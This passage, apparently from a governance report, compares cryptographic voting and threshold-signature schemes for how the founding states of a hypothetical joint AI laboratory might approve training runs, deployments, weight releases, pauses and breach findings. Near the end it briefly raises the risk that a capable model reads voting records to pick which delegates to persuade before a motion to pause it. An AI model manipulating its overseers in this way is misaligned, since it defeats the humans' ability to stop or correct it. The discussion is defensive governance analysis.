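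Related schemes include this kind of selective tracing. *Traceable Signatures from Lattices* (2025) lets an authority trace one chosen user's signatures, and lets users show that they made particular past signatures without revealing their other activity. Its examples are financial, such as a trader settling a dispute over who owns an asset.

Such schemes belong to the family of group signatures, in which any member can sign for the group and the holder of a tracing key can identify the signer. A laboratory that accepted any six ordinary group signatures couldn't tell six approvals from one state signing six times. TAPS extends the idea by requiring a threshold of members to sign. "Threshold group signature" usually means instead that several authorities share the manager's powers while a single member signs.

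Boneh and Komlo also discuss an older ring signature that has several signers and keeps their identities in escrow. Only the tracing authority could check that enough members had signed, so a chip could not use the signature to decide whether to run a model.

### Spreading out the combiner and the auditor

TAPS relies on a single combiner and a single auditor to keep the votes secret. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents DeTAPS, a version that spreads both jobs over the members of a consortium blockchain, a shared record that a group of approved organisations maintains. The blockchain's procedure for agreeing on new entries decides which member combines or traces next, so an attacker can't easily predict which one to bribe or hack.

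Each member does this work inside an enclave, a protected part of an Intel processor that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. The combiner then handles the partial signatures without seeing them. Opening a signature also requires help from several notaries, whom the signers choose for each motion. An encrypted index lets the notaries find the signatures they are responsible for without revealing the notaries' identities.

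The enclave replaces trust in a person with trust in hardware. The security proof against a dishonest combiner assumes that the attacker has only the key that the member uses to sign its results, and that the enclave protects everything else. That assumption is weakest against attackers such as governments with well-funded intelligence services and physical access to the processors. Eight of the nine founders would also have to trust a processor from an American company.

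*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes HiTAPS, a later scheme that doesn't need the blockchain or the enclaves. It keeps one combiner and one auditor, but the signers secretly choose a set of witnesses, and the combiner encrypts the accountable signature so that the auditor can trace it only with help from all of them. When someone requests a trace, each witness uses a secret it shares with the combiner to calculate a tag, looks for the same tag on a public bulletin board, and decides whether the signature is worth opening. HiTAPS2 is a faster variant.

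| Step | DeTAPS | HiTAPS | HiTAPS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining five partial signatures | 86 ms | 217 ms | 137 ms |
| Checking the result | About 10 ms | 131 ms or more | 41 ms |
| Tracing with five notaries or witnesses | 38 ms | 370 ms | About 260 ms |

The researchers ran DeTAPS on a server and HiTAPS on a slower processor, so the columns aren't directly comparable. DeTAPS needs each signer to send 1.34 MB, compared with about 2 KB in HiTAPS. These differences wouldn't matter to a laboratory that votes on a few motions a month.

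Letting the signers choose the notaries or witnesses is a much bigger problem. Six founders that approved a risky motion would pick friends who would never agree to reveal them. In DeTAPS the signers also agree on the notaries face to face or over a secure channel, so they find out who else is approving. If the treaty named the witnesses instead, approving states couldn't choose them. But then the witnesses' identities would be known, and a shared tracing key would do the same job more simply.

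HiTAPS has two further weaknesses. Its combiner decrypts the list of witnesses to know whom to encrypt for, although Li and colleagues set out to hide the witnesses from it. Anyone who broke into the combiner would learn both who had signed and which witnesses to pressure.

The other weakness is in the proof that the combiner encrypted the data for the witnesses correctly. The combiner publishes the encrypted number A, and everyone can calculate δ, a hash of A and a public number. The proof consists mainly of A raised to the power 1/δ. Anyone can calculate that from A without knowing a secret, and the check succeeds for any A. As the paper describes it, this proof would not stop a dishonest combiner from encrypting nonsense, which would leave an approval that nobody could trace. A laboratory would need a corrected proof before it could rely on HiTAPS.

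### Later versions and quantum computers

Boneh and Komlo left a BLS version of TAPS to future work. The Chinese paper *多重宇宙下具有隐私和责任的阈值签名方案* ("A threshold signature scheme with privacy and accountability in the multiverse") presents one. A multiverse is a collection of overlapping groups, each with its own threshold, and whoever checks signatures can define a new group at any time. The scheme is meant for services that report prices to financial applications on blockchains. A laboratory might use this flexibility to set different thresholds for deploying a model and for releasing its weights, or to admit new members.

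Quantum computers threaten secrecy more under TAPS than under FROST or BLS, because a TAPS signature contains the approvers' names in encrypted form. A quantum computer that could solve the discrete logarithm problem could calculate the tracing key from the matching public key and decrypt the names in every approval the laboratory had ever published.

*Lattice Based Threshold Accountable and Private Signature* (2024) presents the first TAPS designed to withstand quantum computers. Founders that want their votes to stay secret for decades should use a scheme of this kind from the start, because switching later would not protect approvals already published.

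## Holding a secret ballot before the keys are used

With most threshold signatures, the combiner learns which founders approved a motion, and no signature records a refusal. The laboratory could avoid both problems by holding a secret ballot first. The founders would post encrypted ballots. A few trustees, people or machines that each hold part of the key to the ballots, would decrypt only the result, and a proof of that result would authorize the action.

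Some internet voting systems already count votes this way, including two that Gaudry (2025) describes in *Outils cryptographiques pour le vote électronique*, a lecture at the Collège de France. The Catholic University of Louvain used Helios to elect its president in 2009. Belenios, a Helios variant that Gaudry helped develop, handles about 1,500 elections a year with some 200,000 voters.

### One ballot among nine founders

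Suppose the founders use such a system to vote on the thirty-day run. The numbers below are again remainders after division by 23, and the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.

1. The laboratory registers the vote on a public board from which nobody can delete anything. It posts the motion, the deadline and the founders' public signing keys. Three trustees choose the secret numbers 3, 5 and 7 and post 2³, 2⁵ and 2⁷, which leave 8, 9 and 13. Multiplied together these leave 16, the public key for the ballots. Each trustee also proves that it knows its secret, which prevents the rogue-key attack.
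2. Each founder's device turns an approval into 1 and a refusal into 0, and picks a random number r. It posts two numbers, 2^r and 16^r × 2^vote, with its signature and a proof that the vote is 0 or 1.
3. After the deadline, anyone can multiply all the first numbers together and all the second numbers together. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the two products are an encryption of the total number of approvals.
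4. The trustees decrypt only this total. Each raises the first product, 3, to the power of its secret, which gives 4, 13 and 2. Multiplied together these leave 12. Dividing the second product, 18, by 12 gives 13, since 12 × 13 = 156 leaves 18. Because 13 is what 2⁷ leaves, seven founders approved.
5. The chips check the ballots, the total and the trustees' proofs, and run the model for thirty days.

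| Founder | Vote | Random number | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Canada | 0 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Australia | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 4 | 16 | 18 |
| Japan | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Germany | 1 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| *Product* | | | *3* | *18* |

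The board shows only the last two columns. Canada refused and Australia approved, but their second numbers are both 6. With numbers this small, anyone could find the random numbers by trial, but nobody knows how to do so with numbers of a realistic size. A refusal also leaves a record now, so the other members can tell a founder that voted no from one whose device broke.

### Why nobody can cheat in the count

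As with the hidden bits in TAPS, the device has to prove that its ballot contains either 0 or 1, without showing which. Otherwise an opponent of the motion could encrypt −1 and cancel another founder's approval. The device supplies two proofs, one for each value, each with its own challenge number. Someone who can choose the challenge in advance can fake such a proof. The device may choose one of the two challenges, but the two must add up to a hash that it can't control, so it can fake only one of the proofs, and a founder that had encrypted 2 would have to fake both.

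The trustees also prove that they decrypted correctly. For example, the trustee whose secret is 3 and whose public number is 8 received 3 and returned 4, so it has to show that it used the same secret to compute 8 and 4. It picks a random number, 7, and posts the remainders of 2⁷ and 3⁷ after division by 23, which are 13 and 2. If the challenge is 2, it returns 7 + 2 × 3 = 13, which leaves 2 after division by 11. Anyone can check that 2² and 13 × 8² both leave 4 after division by 23, and that 3² and 2 × 4² both leave 9. An auditor with a TAPS tracing key could use the same kind of proof to show that it had not framed anyone. Gaudry points out that even if all the trustees are dishonest, they can read the votes but can't change the result.

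Another danger is that Australia could post a copy of Canada's ballot as its own, so that Canada's vote would count twice. To prevent this, the hash in the validity proof should include the founder's name, and the board should reject duplicates.

Someone who controls the board might also leave ballots out. Under a fixed six-of-nine threshold, this can only reduce the number of approvals, so it could block a motion but not pass one. At CITES, where a proposal needs two-thirds of those voting, someone who left out votes against a proposal could get it adopted. Each founder should still check that its own ballot is on the board.

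### Hiding the count from the counters

The trustees in the example learn that seven of the nine founders approved, which reveals a good deal about each vote. They could announce only that the motion passed. *Kryvos* calls this approach "publicly tally-hiding", and its system lets outsiders verify the announced result, but the authorities still know the full count. *Kite* can also reveal only the winner, but its tallying authority decrypts the totals first. This may be enough for a company's shareholders, but if the trustees come from governments, those governments will probably learn the count too.

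To keep the count from the trustees, the system has to test whether at least six founders approved without decrypting the number. Multiplying encrypted ballots only adds the votes inside them. A comparison also requires multiplying the votes, which means turning encryptions of two bits, x and y, into an encryption of x × y. Gaudry explains a method that Schoenmakers and Tuyls published in 2004:

1. Anyone can turn the encryption of y into an encryption of 2y − 1, so that 1 stays 1 and 0 becomes −1.
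2. Each trustee in turn secretly chooses 1 or −1 and multiplies both encrypted values by it. It adds fresh randomness, so that nobody can see whether it changed the signs, and proves that it treated both values alike.
3. The trustees together decrypt the second value. As long as one trustee keeps its choice secret, this is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever y was, so it reveals nothing.
4. Anyone can multiply the first value, which is still encrypted, by the number the trustees decrypted. The sign changes cancel and leave x(2y − 1). Adding x and halving the result gives xy.

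For example, suppose x is 1 and y is 0, so the values start as 1 and −1. If the trustees choose −1, 1 and 1, the values become −1 and 1. The trustees decrypt the 1, and −1 × 1 = −1. Adding x gives 0, and half of that is 0, the right answer.

The trustees can use this step to count the nine ballots in binary. The total has four binary digits, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. At least six founders approved if the digit worth 8 is 1, or if the digits worth 4 and 2 are both 1. Twelve multiplications are enough to add the ballots, and one more checks whether the total is at least six. The trustees then decrypt only the answer, "passed" or "failed". They could also disclose a range, as in Gaudry's example of announcing that a candidate won with between 50% and 60% of the votes.

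More complicated voting rules take much longer to count because the trustees have to exchange messages for every multiplication. Gaudry reports times for a Condorcet count, in which voters rank the candidates and the winner is the one who beats each of the others head to head. With three trustees, the count takes under two minutes for 64 voters and five candidates, but almost nine hours for 1,024 voters and 20 candidates. A count for nine founders ranking a few companies would be near the fast end of that range.

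Cortier, Gaudry and Yang collected methods like these in a 2022 toolbox for verifiable counting that hides the totals. Küsters, Liedtke and colleagues presented a complete system, *Ordinos*. They say it is the first that is provably secure, verifiable and able to hide the tally even from the trustees, and they mention boardrooms and juries as places that need such a system. The trustees add the ballots as in Helios, then jointly compute whatever result the rules call for, such as the winner alone.

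Küsters and colleagues prove that fraud is no harder for observers to detect when the system publishes less, because the checks concern the ballots and the proofs. Detection depends on how often voters audit their devices and look for their ballots on the board. If each of these checks has a 90% chance of taking place, an attacker has at most a 10% chance of changing one vote undetected, and at most a 1% chance of changing two. The proof assumes that the board and the separate device each voter uses for checking are honest.

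### Li and Li's weighted ballot

Forethought's plan gives members votes of different weights, so an exact total could reveal almost everything about how they voted. *Enforcing Winner-Only Disclosure* (Li and Li, 2026) presents a protocol for this case, designed for DAOs. The paper is a preprint, first posted in August 2026 and revised in October, so outside reviewers may not yet have checked its proofs.

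Each voter has a registered weight and casts a ballot containing an encrypted number and a proof that this number is either zero or exactly that weight. Five trustees add the encrypted numbers, use the toolbox by Cortier, Gaudry and Yang to compare the sum with the threshold under encryption, and decrypt only the decision. No participant ever sees the weighted total. Li and Li stress that publishing only the winner is different from computing only the winner, because a system that decrypts the total to reach its decision still reveals the total to whoever runs it. A public checking program confirms that the computation used exactly the ballots that the voting software accepted.

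The preprint claims that the result is correct even if all five trustees are malicious, and that the total stays secret if an attacker controls any four of them. The proof assumes the attacker chooses those four in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who watches the vote and then decides whom to bribe. If four trustees can't open anything, all five must take part, and any one of them can prevent a result.

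With 1,024 voters, the encrypted count took 157 seconds and an independent check took 115. The whole process took 28.5 minutes, mostly because each ballot needs a proof. Nine founders would need less than 1% as many proofs. Li and Li also ran the protocol on a public test network.

Under Forethought's double majority, a major decision must pass two tests. The trustees should combine the two results under encryption and decrypt only whether the decision passed both, because revealing each result separately would help observers narrow down how each state voted. Li and Li's abstract describes only one threshold, so a second would need its own proof.

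### Trustees or share holders

After a secret ballot, someone still has to use the key to run the model. The simplest arrangement would be to give the trustees the key to the weights and tell them to use it whenever a motion passes, but the founders' shares would then no longer enforce anything. If three of five trustees were enough to use the key, any three could refuse to carry out a decision, or run the model without a vote. States that joined because any action needed six of them would be relying on the trustees to follow the vote.

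Instead, the chips could check the proof of the result themselves. Aragon's *Introducing Confidential Voting with Zama*, which describes the company's own product for DAOs, gives an example of how this can work. When voting ends, several parties jointly decrypt the totals and return them with a proof. If the proposal has enough support, the software carries it out automatically.

Under this arrangement, the trustees can't invent an approval, because the chips also check the founders' signatures on the ballots. A forger would need the signing keys of six founders, so these keys do the work that the key shares did before. The trustees can still refuse to open the count:

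| Who authorizes the action | Who could act without a vote? | Who could block a motion that has support? |
|---|---|---|
| Six of nine founders, with key shares | Six founders | Four founders |
| Three of five trustees, after the count | Three trustees | Three trustees |
| Chips that check the proof, with three of five trustees needed to open the count | Whoever holds six founders' signing keys | Three trustees |
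| Chips that check the proof, with all five trustees needed | Whoever holds six founders' signing keys | One trustee |

In every row, someone who broke the chips could also act without a vote.

The chips would need to check much more than one signature. *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting*, a forum post by a developer who built such a system alone, argues that adding encrypted ballots is the easy part. The harder part is specifying what a proof must cover for the sum to represent an election. In the laboratory's case, the proof would have to show that:

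- each ballot came from a registered founder, and no founder had more than one ballot
- the ballots were for this motion, and not last month's
- every ballot contained a valid vote
- the trustees applied the treaty's threshold and decrypted correctly.

Gaudry notes that modern proof systems can produce very short proofs of almost any statement, so one proof might replace all these checks. But a mistake in the program that verifies that proof could still let a false approval through.

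### Who should open the count

Trustees have also failed in ordinary elections. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the field's main professional body, annulled its election because one of three trustees had lost his key and all three keys were needed to decrypt the result. The repeat election required only two of the three keys, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

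Another problem is that trustees may not act independently. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, found that trustees in real elections often press the buttons they are told to press, on devices that the organizers supply. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, the election administrator kept the trustees' devices in safes, along with thumb drives holding copies of their keys. Foreign ministries could do better, since they can afford their own experts and equipment.

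That is a reason to make the founders the trustees. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025) describes a system in which voters can hold the decryption shares, and each publishes its partial decryption with a proof of correctness. If any six of the nine founders can open the count, four are needed to block it. A motion that passes has at most three opponents, so they can't block the count without help from a founder that approved the motion. If seven founders were needed to open the count, three opponents could block it.

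Canada's ballot is on the board, so the same six founders could secretly decrypt it. Benaloh and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice extra decryptions in today's elections. They suggest giving the shares to secure hardware that logs every decryption, deletes its keys after the election and publishes signed statements that it has done so. If the hardware is sound, the founders can verify that nobody has read individual ballots. If the laboratory kept the keys instead, an auditor could open ballots after an accident and also learn who had refused, which TAPS does not reveal.

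Founders that act as trustees also have to create the ballot key safely. Most election systems that need only some of the trustees to decrypt use Torben Pedersen's method to create the key. Benaloh and colleagues show that this method is unsafe when most trustees are dishonest, because a dishonest trustee that publishes its numbers last can mount a rogue-key attack that the honest trustees' checks don't catch. The founders would therefore need a corrected version. Belenios and ElectionGuard, another voting system, add proofs that prevent the attack.

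The laboratory could do without trustees by using time-lock puzzles, which take a computer a set amount of time to solve, however many machines are available. Zhu's *Building Cicada* describes a voting system in which each ballot is such a puzzle and anyone can combine the ballots into a single puzzle that contains the total. Nobody can block the result, but anyone can also solve the individual ballots, so the votes stay secret only while voting continues, unless the system separately hides who cast each ballot. This would suit a laboratory that intends to publish names but doesn't want a vote buyer to watch the approvals arrive.

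### Real and dummy shares

The founders could keep control in their own key shares if every founder took part in every signing, whether or not it approved. An approving founder would enter its real partial signature, and a refusing founder would enter a dummy. No one, including the combiner, should be able to tell the two apart. Encrypted filler would not be enough, because it hides approvals from anyone watching the network, but a combiner can tell filler from a partial signature.

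One way to do this would be the following. It is a sketch, without a security proof.

1. Every founder's device posts an encrypted bit and an encrypted message. If the bit is 1, the message contains the founder's partial signature on the motion. If it is 0, the message contains filler. A proof shows that one of the two is true without showing which.
2. The nine devices add the bits under encryption and compare the total with six.
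3. If the motion has passed, the devices jointly select six real partial signatures, apply the weights for that group and decrypt only the joined signature. Otherwise they decrypt only the word "failed".

The advantage over trustees is that a refusing founder's share never enters the computation. Even if attackers corrupted the joint count, they could not turn five approvals into a signature, because the sixth partial signature would not exist.

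*BVOT* (2020), a protocol for boardroom votes, has something in common with this sketch. It uses encryption that allows anyone to compute the tally only when all the votes are included, so every voter has to contribute. But it produces a count and not a signature that a chip could check. Before relying on dummy shares, the laboratory would need cryptographers to prove several things:

- Five real partial signatures are never enough, and a failed motion doesn't leave behind partial signatures that someone could complete later.
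- Eight founders that pool everything they have seen learn nothing about the ninth's vote beyond what the result implies.
- Cheating doesn't reveal votes. If a founder could send a malformed message that made the computation fail only when Canada's share was real, the failure would show that Canada had approved.
- The devices can identify a founder that sabotages the computation without opening the honest founders' messages.
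- No founder can see the result and drop out before the others learn it.

Attendance would be the main practical difficulty. If all nine devices must take part, any founder can stop the laboratory by switching off its own. The other founders could replace an absent founder's message with a dummy, which would count as a refusal. Staying away would then reveal a founder's refusal, which it could keep secret by attending and entering a dummy. The treaty could reasonably punish absence, because a state could refuse without staying away.

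### Proving a vote to someone else

A state can prove how it voted on an encrypted ballot by revealing the random number it used to encrypt the vote. Suppose Canada tells a vote buyer that its number was 5. The buyer divides 2⁵ and 16⁵ by 23 and checks that the remainders are 9 and 6, the two numbers on Canada's ballot. The second number would have been 12 if Canada had approved, so the buyer knows that Canada refused. In a threshold signature, only states that approve can prove their vote, by showing their partial signature. With encrypted ballots, states that refuse can prove it too, so a buyer who wants to block a motion can also check that a state voted as agreed.

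Ordinos has a rule that reflects this problem. A voter who distrusts its device may ask the device to reveal the random numbers used to prepare a ballot, but the system then rejects that ballot and the voter has to prepare another.

Voters can also use rankings as receipts, even if the random numbers stay secret. Gaudry describes how voters who rank 20 candidates can mark their ballots through the order of the last few places. A buyer could assign each founder a different order and look for it among the decrypted rankings. Counting under encryption prevents this because nobody sees the individual rankings.

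In a receipt-free system, the voter doesn't know the complete random number used in the posted ballot. A server could receive Canada's ballot, 9 and 6, and add its own random number, such as 9. The ballot on the board would then be 8 and 2, whose random number is 14. Canada knows only its own random number, 5, so it can no longer open the ballot to prove its vote to a buyer.

Canada still needs to know that the server did not change its vote. The server can prove that either the new ballot contains the same vote as the old one or the server knows Canada's secret key. Canada has kept its key secret, so the proof convinces it that its vote is unchanged. The proof does not convince a buyer, because Canada could have used its own key to produce the same proof for any ballot. Cryptographers call this a designated-verifier proof. The scheme fails if the server cooperates with the buyer, or if the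 buyer can intercept Canada's original ballot on its way to the server.

Other systems are meant to protect voters who are being coerced. *Improved Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections through Deniable Re-Voting* (Achenbach, Kempka and colleagues, 2015) proposes letting such a voter vote again later to overwrite the first choice, and explains that this helps only if the coercer can't tell whether the voter did so. Belenios also accepts replacement ballots, but it marks the old one as obsolete, so a coercer reading the board would notice. Civitas, which Bernhard and colleagues discuss, lets a voter under pressure use an invalid credential, and later removes those ballots without identifying the voters.

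These defences work better against a foreign power blackmailing a delegate than against a government selling its vote. The delegate needs only a short time alone before the deadline, but a government that wants to sell its vote could let the buyer's agent sit beside its device until voting closed, or give the agent the device.

Whether governments would accept a system in which they can't prove how they voted is a matter of judgment. They already do so in secret elections at the IAEA and the OPCW, where paper ballots normally leave a state nothing to show afterwards. A state under pressure from a stronger ally might welcome being able to say truthfully that it has no proof. But a founder that had refused a run that ended in an accident would want proof, and so would a government whose parliament doubted its word. A proof that convinces only the state itself would also be hard to explain to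 governments that distrusted the voting machines at CITES.

A designated-verifier proof might satisfy a parliament without giving a vote buyer useful evidence. The server could address its proof to a parliamentary committee's key instead of Canada's, and the government could show the committee its original ballot and random number. A buyer who later obtained the proof from the committee would know that the committee could have forged it. The server would have to send the proof directly to the committee, because a government that received it first could show it to a buyer as something only the server could have produced.

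## Choosing a disclosure rule for each decision

The nine founders could use different disclosure rules for different decisions. For example, they could elect a director by secret ballot and still publish the names of the states that amended the treaty. The treaty should fix the rule for each kind of decision in advance, so that no state has to ask for secrecy in public, as states do at CITES.

The drafter can choose among five rules:

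- Open: everyone can see which states approved.
- Members only: the founders can see the names, but outsiders can't.
- Traceable on cause: the names stay hidden unless an auditor opens the vote on grounds listed in the treaty.
- Disclosed after a delay: the laboratory publishes the names on a fixed date.
- Secret: nobody learns the names, beyond what the result implies.

### A procedure for the drafter

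For each decision, the drafter can work through these steps:

1. Calculate what the result reveals under the majority that the treaty requires. If the result shows how a state voted, or if the state has to act on its vote in public afterwards, hiding the vote achieves little. Choose an open vote, or a delayed one if early publication would do damage.
2. Ask how much harm the decision could do outside the laboratory, and whether the founders could undo it. If the harm could be serious and lasting, somebody must be able to find out who approved, which rules out a fully secret vote.
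3. Ask whether members have to know how the others voted in order to keep their side of a bargain. If they do, choose members only.
4. Ask who could punish a state for its vote. If only outsiders could, members only is enough. If another founder could, choose between traceable on cause and secret.
5. If a decision could do lasting harm and also expose states to retaliation by a founder, ask whether the harm would be an event that a court could recognise. An accident in a data centre would be, so traceable on cause works. If nobody could connect the harm to the decision, nobody could show cause, and the laboratory should name the approving states as soon as the motion passes.

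If two rules seem equally good and an encrypted record exists, the founders should start with the rule that hides more, because they can publish names later but can't make published names secret again.

### Strict majorities reveal more

The majority a treaty requires affects how well it can hide votes. The table assumes, as before, that each of the nine founders is equally likely to approve or refuse, and that the laboratory announces only "passed" or "failed".

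| Approvals needed | Chance that Canada approved, after "passed" | Chance that Canada approved, after "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 64% | 36% |
| 6 of 9 | 72% | 43% |
| 7 of 9 | 80% | 47% |
| 8 of 9 | 90% | 49% |
| 9 of 9 | 100% | 50% |

Under a strict threshold, a secret ballot does more to hide the states that block a motion than the states that approve one. International bodies tend to keep their strictest rules for their most important decisions. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the fusion project ITER requires unanimity to choose its director-general, set its budget or admit a member. If such a vote succeeds, everyone knows who supported it, even if the ballot was secret. The overview is a rough note that took about 20 hours and draws partly on conversations with language models, so a drafter should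 check the rules it reports against the treaties.

When there are few members, the result alone can also reveal how each state voted. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries jointly back one laboratory. If both had to approve a motion, a pass would reveal both votes, and a failure would show a state that had approved it that the other had refused.

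### Eight decisions

The rules in this table are reasoned judgments, not findings. No joint laboratory has tried them, and a drafter who worries more about unaccountable ministers than about foreign pressure could reasonably choose more open rules.

| Decision | Best case for openness | Best case for secrecy | Rule | Matching scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a large training run | Members share the cost and give up their own runs, so they need to know who is committed | Names and dates would show rivals how far the project has got | Members only, then public after a delay | Accountable multisignature, in a log that only members can read until the date |
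| Deploying a model | People harmed by the model can find out who approved it | A founder can refuse an ally's proposal without a quarrel | Traceable on cause | TAPS |
| Decrypting or releasing weights | Nobody can recall a copy, so the approving states should answer for it | A founder under threat can help to block the release | Secret if the motion fails, open if it passes | Encrypted ballot that hides the total, then an accountable multisignature |
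| Electing the director | Parliaments can see whether their governments traded the vote | The winner will have power over states that voted for someone else | Secret | Receipt-free encrypted ballot, or paper |
| Declaring a member in breach | The accused state and the public can judge whether the process was fair | A powerful member can punish its accusers | Public finding by a panel, secret ballot on overturning it, open vote on penalties | Receipt-free encrypted ballot, then signed statements |
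| Pausing or restarting work | A false alarm is a cheap way to sabotage the project | A state that fears blame will be slow to raise the alarm | Traceable on cause | TAPS, with a lower threshold for pausing than for restarting |
| Routine access | Members can check that nobody gets better access than the rest | Requests show what a government is working on | Members only | Separate signatures by two officials, in a members' log |
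| Amending the treaty | An amendment changes every member's obligations | Governments need room to compromise | Open vote after private talks | Signed approvals |

#### Training runs

A founder that votes for a training run also promises to help pay for it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) projects that a leading run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, while Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. In Forethought's draft treaty, members agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approves. Each founder therefore has good reason to ask which others support a run, and a founder that refused might be planning one of its own.

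If the public isn't supposed to see the names yet, an accountable signature is risky because anyone who obtains a leaked copy can confirm who signed. The founders could instead hold a roll-call vote in a closed room and approve the run with a private threshold signature. Leaked minutes would be easier to deny, but they would also be weaker evidence after an accident. For a run this expensive, the accountable signature is probably worth the risk of a leak.

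#### Deployment

Since a major decision can't pass without the United States, TAPS would protect only the other eight founders. It also proves only that six founders approved, not that they held two-thirds of the votes. Until cryptographers extend the proof to cover voting weights, the founders would have to run a separate encrypted ballot for the vote-share test or drop that test.

#### Pausing and restarting

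A pause doesn't always need a vote. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models a decision about an AI agent as the release of a metered amount of computing through a signed hardware licence. If the laboratory licensed its runs this way, a run would stop when its allowance ran out unless six founders approved more. Four founders could end it by doing nothing, and none of them would have to openly demand a halt. In the paper's model, members have an incentive to be honest about halting without any further condition, but they have an incentive to be honest about authorizing only if stakes are limited. That condition may not hold in a project in which one state holds 52%.

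An emergency stop in the middle of a licence is different because somebody has to act. A founder that could do this alone could sabotage the project, so the treaty might require three signatures. An auditor could trace the signatures if a panel found that the signers knew the alarm was false. Forethought proposes kill switches that the leaders of all founding members can access, but doesn't say whether one leader could use them alone.

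*Resourced Authority* also names as its central open question the risk that an AI system will manipulate the voters who govern it. A capable model that could read a list of votes could identify which delegates to persuade before the next motion to pause it. Whichever disclosure rule the founders choose, they should keep voting records off any computer the model can reach.

#### Access

States may try to get copies of the weights by describing their requests as requests for access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that members may want the weights themselves, partly because running a model in several countries is faster and more efficient. The treaty should therefore sort requests by what leaves the laboratory. If a state would receive a readable copy, the vote counts as a vote on releasing the weights. If it would only send questions to a model in the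 laboratory's data centres, two officials from different countries can approve the request under a standing rule.

#### The director

Forethought's plan doesn't list choosing a director as a major decision, so a simple majority would be enough. The United States could then appoint the director alone, and a secret ballot would protect votes that couldn't change the result. To make secrecy useful, the treaty could give each founder one vote in this election and require five or six votes to win.

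#### Amendments

Governments normally have to ratify an amendment at home, which makes their position public anyway. The danger is that a later majority could amend the disclosure rule itself to open ballots that states had cast under a promise of secrecy. The treaty should apply any change only to future votes, and the founders should destroy each year's tracing key once the time limit for claims has passed, unless they have agreed to publish it.

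### Releasing a model's weights

Suppose the United States proposes to publish a model's weights so that its companies can build on them. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand think this is too dangerous, but all four depend on American chips and military support. The other four founders agree with the United States.

The release would be permanent, and an attacker who used the model might leave no sign of which model it was, so tracing votes on cause could fail because no one could prove a cause. But if the vote were open, the United States would know who the four opponents were, and some of them might give in. The founders can deal with both problems by voting twice.

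The first vote is a receipt-free encrypted ballot that reveals only "passed" or "failed". Five founders approve, so the motion fails. Everyone knows how the United States voted, but if each of the other eight seemed equally likely to approve or refuse, the result lowers the estimated probability that Canada approved from 50% to only 39%. The United States can ask its allies to prove that they approved, but even those that did cannot prove it.

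Suppose instead that new safety tests convince the Netherlands and New Zealand. Seven founders approve, and the laboratory announces "passed", which would raise the estimate for Canada to 69%. At least six founders must now sign the release with an accountable multisignature. The laboratory publishes the signers' names immediately, so everyone can see that Canada and Germany did not sign. The United States could still punish them, but it already has the outcome it wanted.

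The first vote also protects against Dal Bó's nine-dollar offer. A buyer could still use the offer to collect signatures in the second vote, but would first have to win the secret vote.

Some governments might approve in secret and then refuse to sign. The weights would then stay locked, which is the right default for an irreversible decision, but the public would see that the two votes differed, which would embarrass everyone involved.

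### Finding a powerful member in breach

Suppose inspectors conclude that the United States has secretly trained a model outside the project. Under Forethought's draft treaty, enforcement requires two-thirds of the vote share. The other members together hold 48%, so they could not find the United States in breach without its own vote.

Excluding the accused state from the vote helps only partly. A finding would still need 32 of the remaining 48 points, or two-thirds, and the other eight founders have 15. They would need at least 17 more from later members and countries in good standing, many of which would also fear American retaliation. Secrecy would make a yes vote safer, but a finding by anonymous governments would be easy to dismiss as a conspiracy.

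A World Trade Organization procedure suits this problem better. The organization's members automatically adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it. In the laboratory, a panel of independent experts could examine the inspectors' evidence and publish its finding with reasons. The finding would stand unless all nine founders voted to overturn it, so no government would have to vote against the United States.

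The vote on overturning should be secret. In an open vote, the founders could give in one after another, because the last to hold out would stand alone. If the ballot is secret and the laboratory announces only that the finding stands, the United States learns only that at least one of eight allies held out. If each ally was equally likely to hold out or go along, 255 of the 256 possible voting patterns fit that announcement, and Canada held out in 128 of them, so the estimated probability that Canada held out rises from 50% to 50.2%.

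This works only if the inspectors bring the case. If Canada had filed the complaint, everyone would know which founder had saved the finding.

The vote on penalties should be open, because the penalties would be visible. Forethought mentions that suppliers could threaten to withhold chips or the lithography machines used to make them. The Netherlands, whose company ASML builds the most advanced of these machines, couldn't stop deliveries unnoticed.

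A powerful member could still sabotage the panel by blocking appointments to it. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which since December 2019 has had too few members to hear cases. To prevent this, the founders should agree on a long list of experts when they sign the treaty and draw each panel from it by lot.

The same procedure would have to apply to New Zealand, because a treaty can't guarantee secrecy only when the accused state is strong. Voters need to know the disclosure rule before they know which state is accused.

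### What the published proposals say

Published plans for joint laboratories say little about who should be able to see the votes. Forethought gives the most detail on voting, including voting shares, majorities and a list of major decisions, but neither its note nor its draft treaty has a rule on disclosing votes. Its overview of about twenty international organisations compares how they weight and count votes but does not discuss whether ballots are open or secret.

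In a blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of middle-sized AI powers without the United States or China. Member states would oversee a leadership that can act quickly. They specify neither a voting rule nor a disclosure rule, and they let the founders decide whether to license the models or release them openly. If no member held a majority of the votes, results would reveal less about how each member voted, so secret ballots would protect members more.

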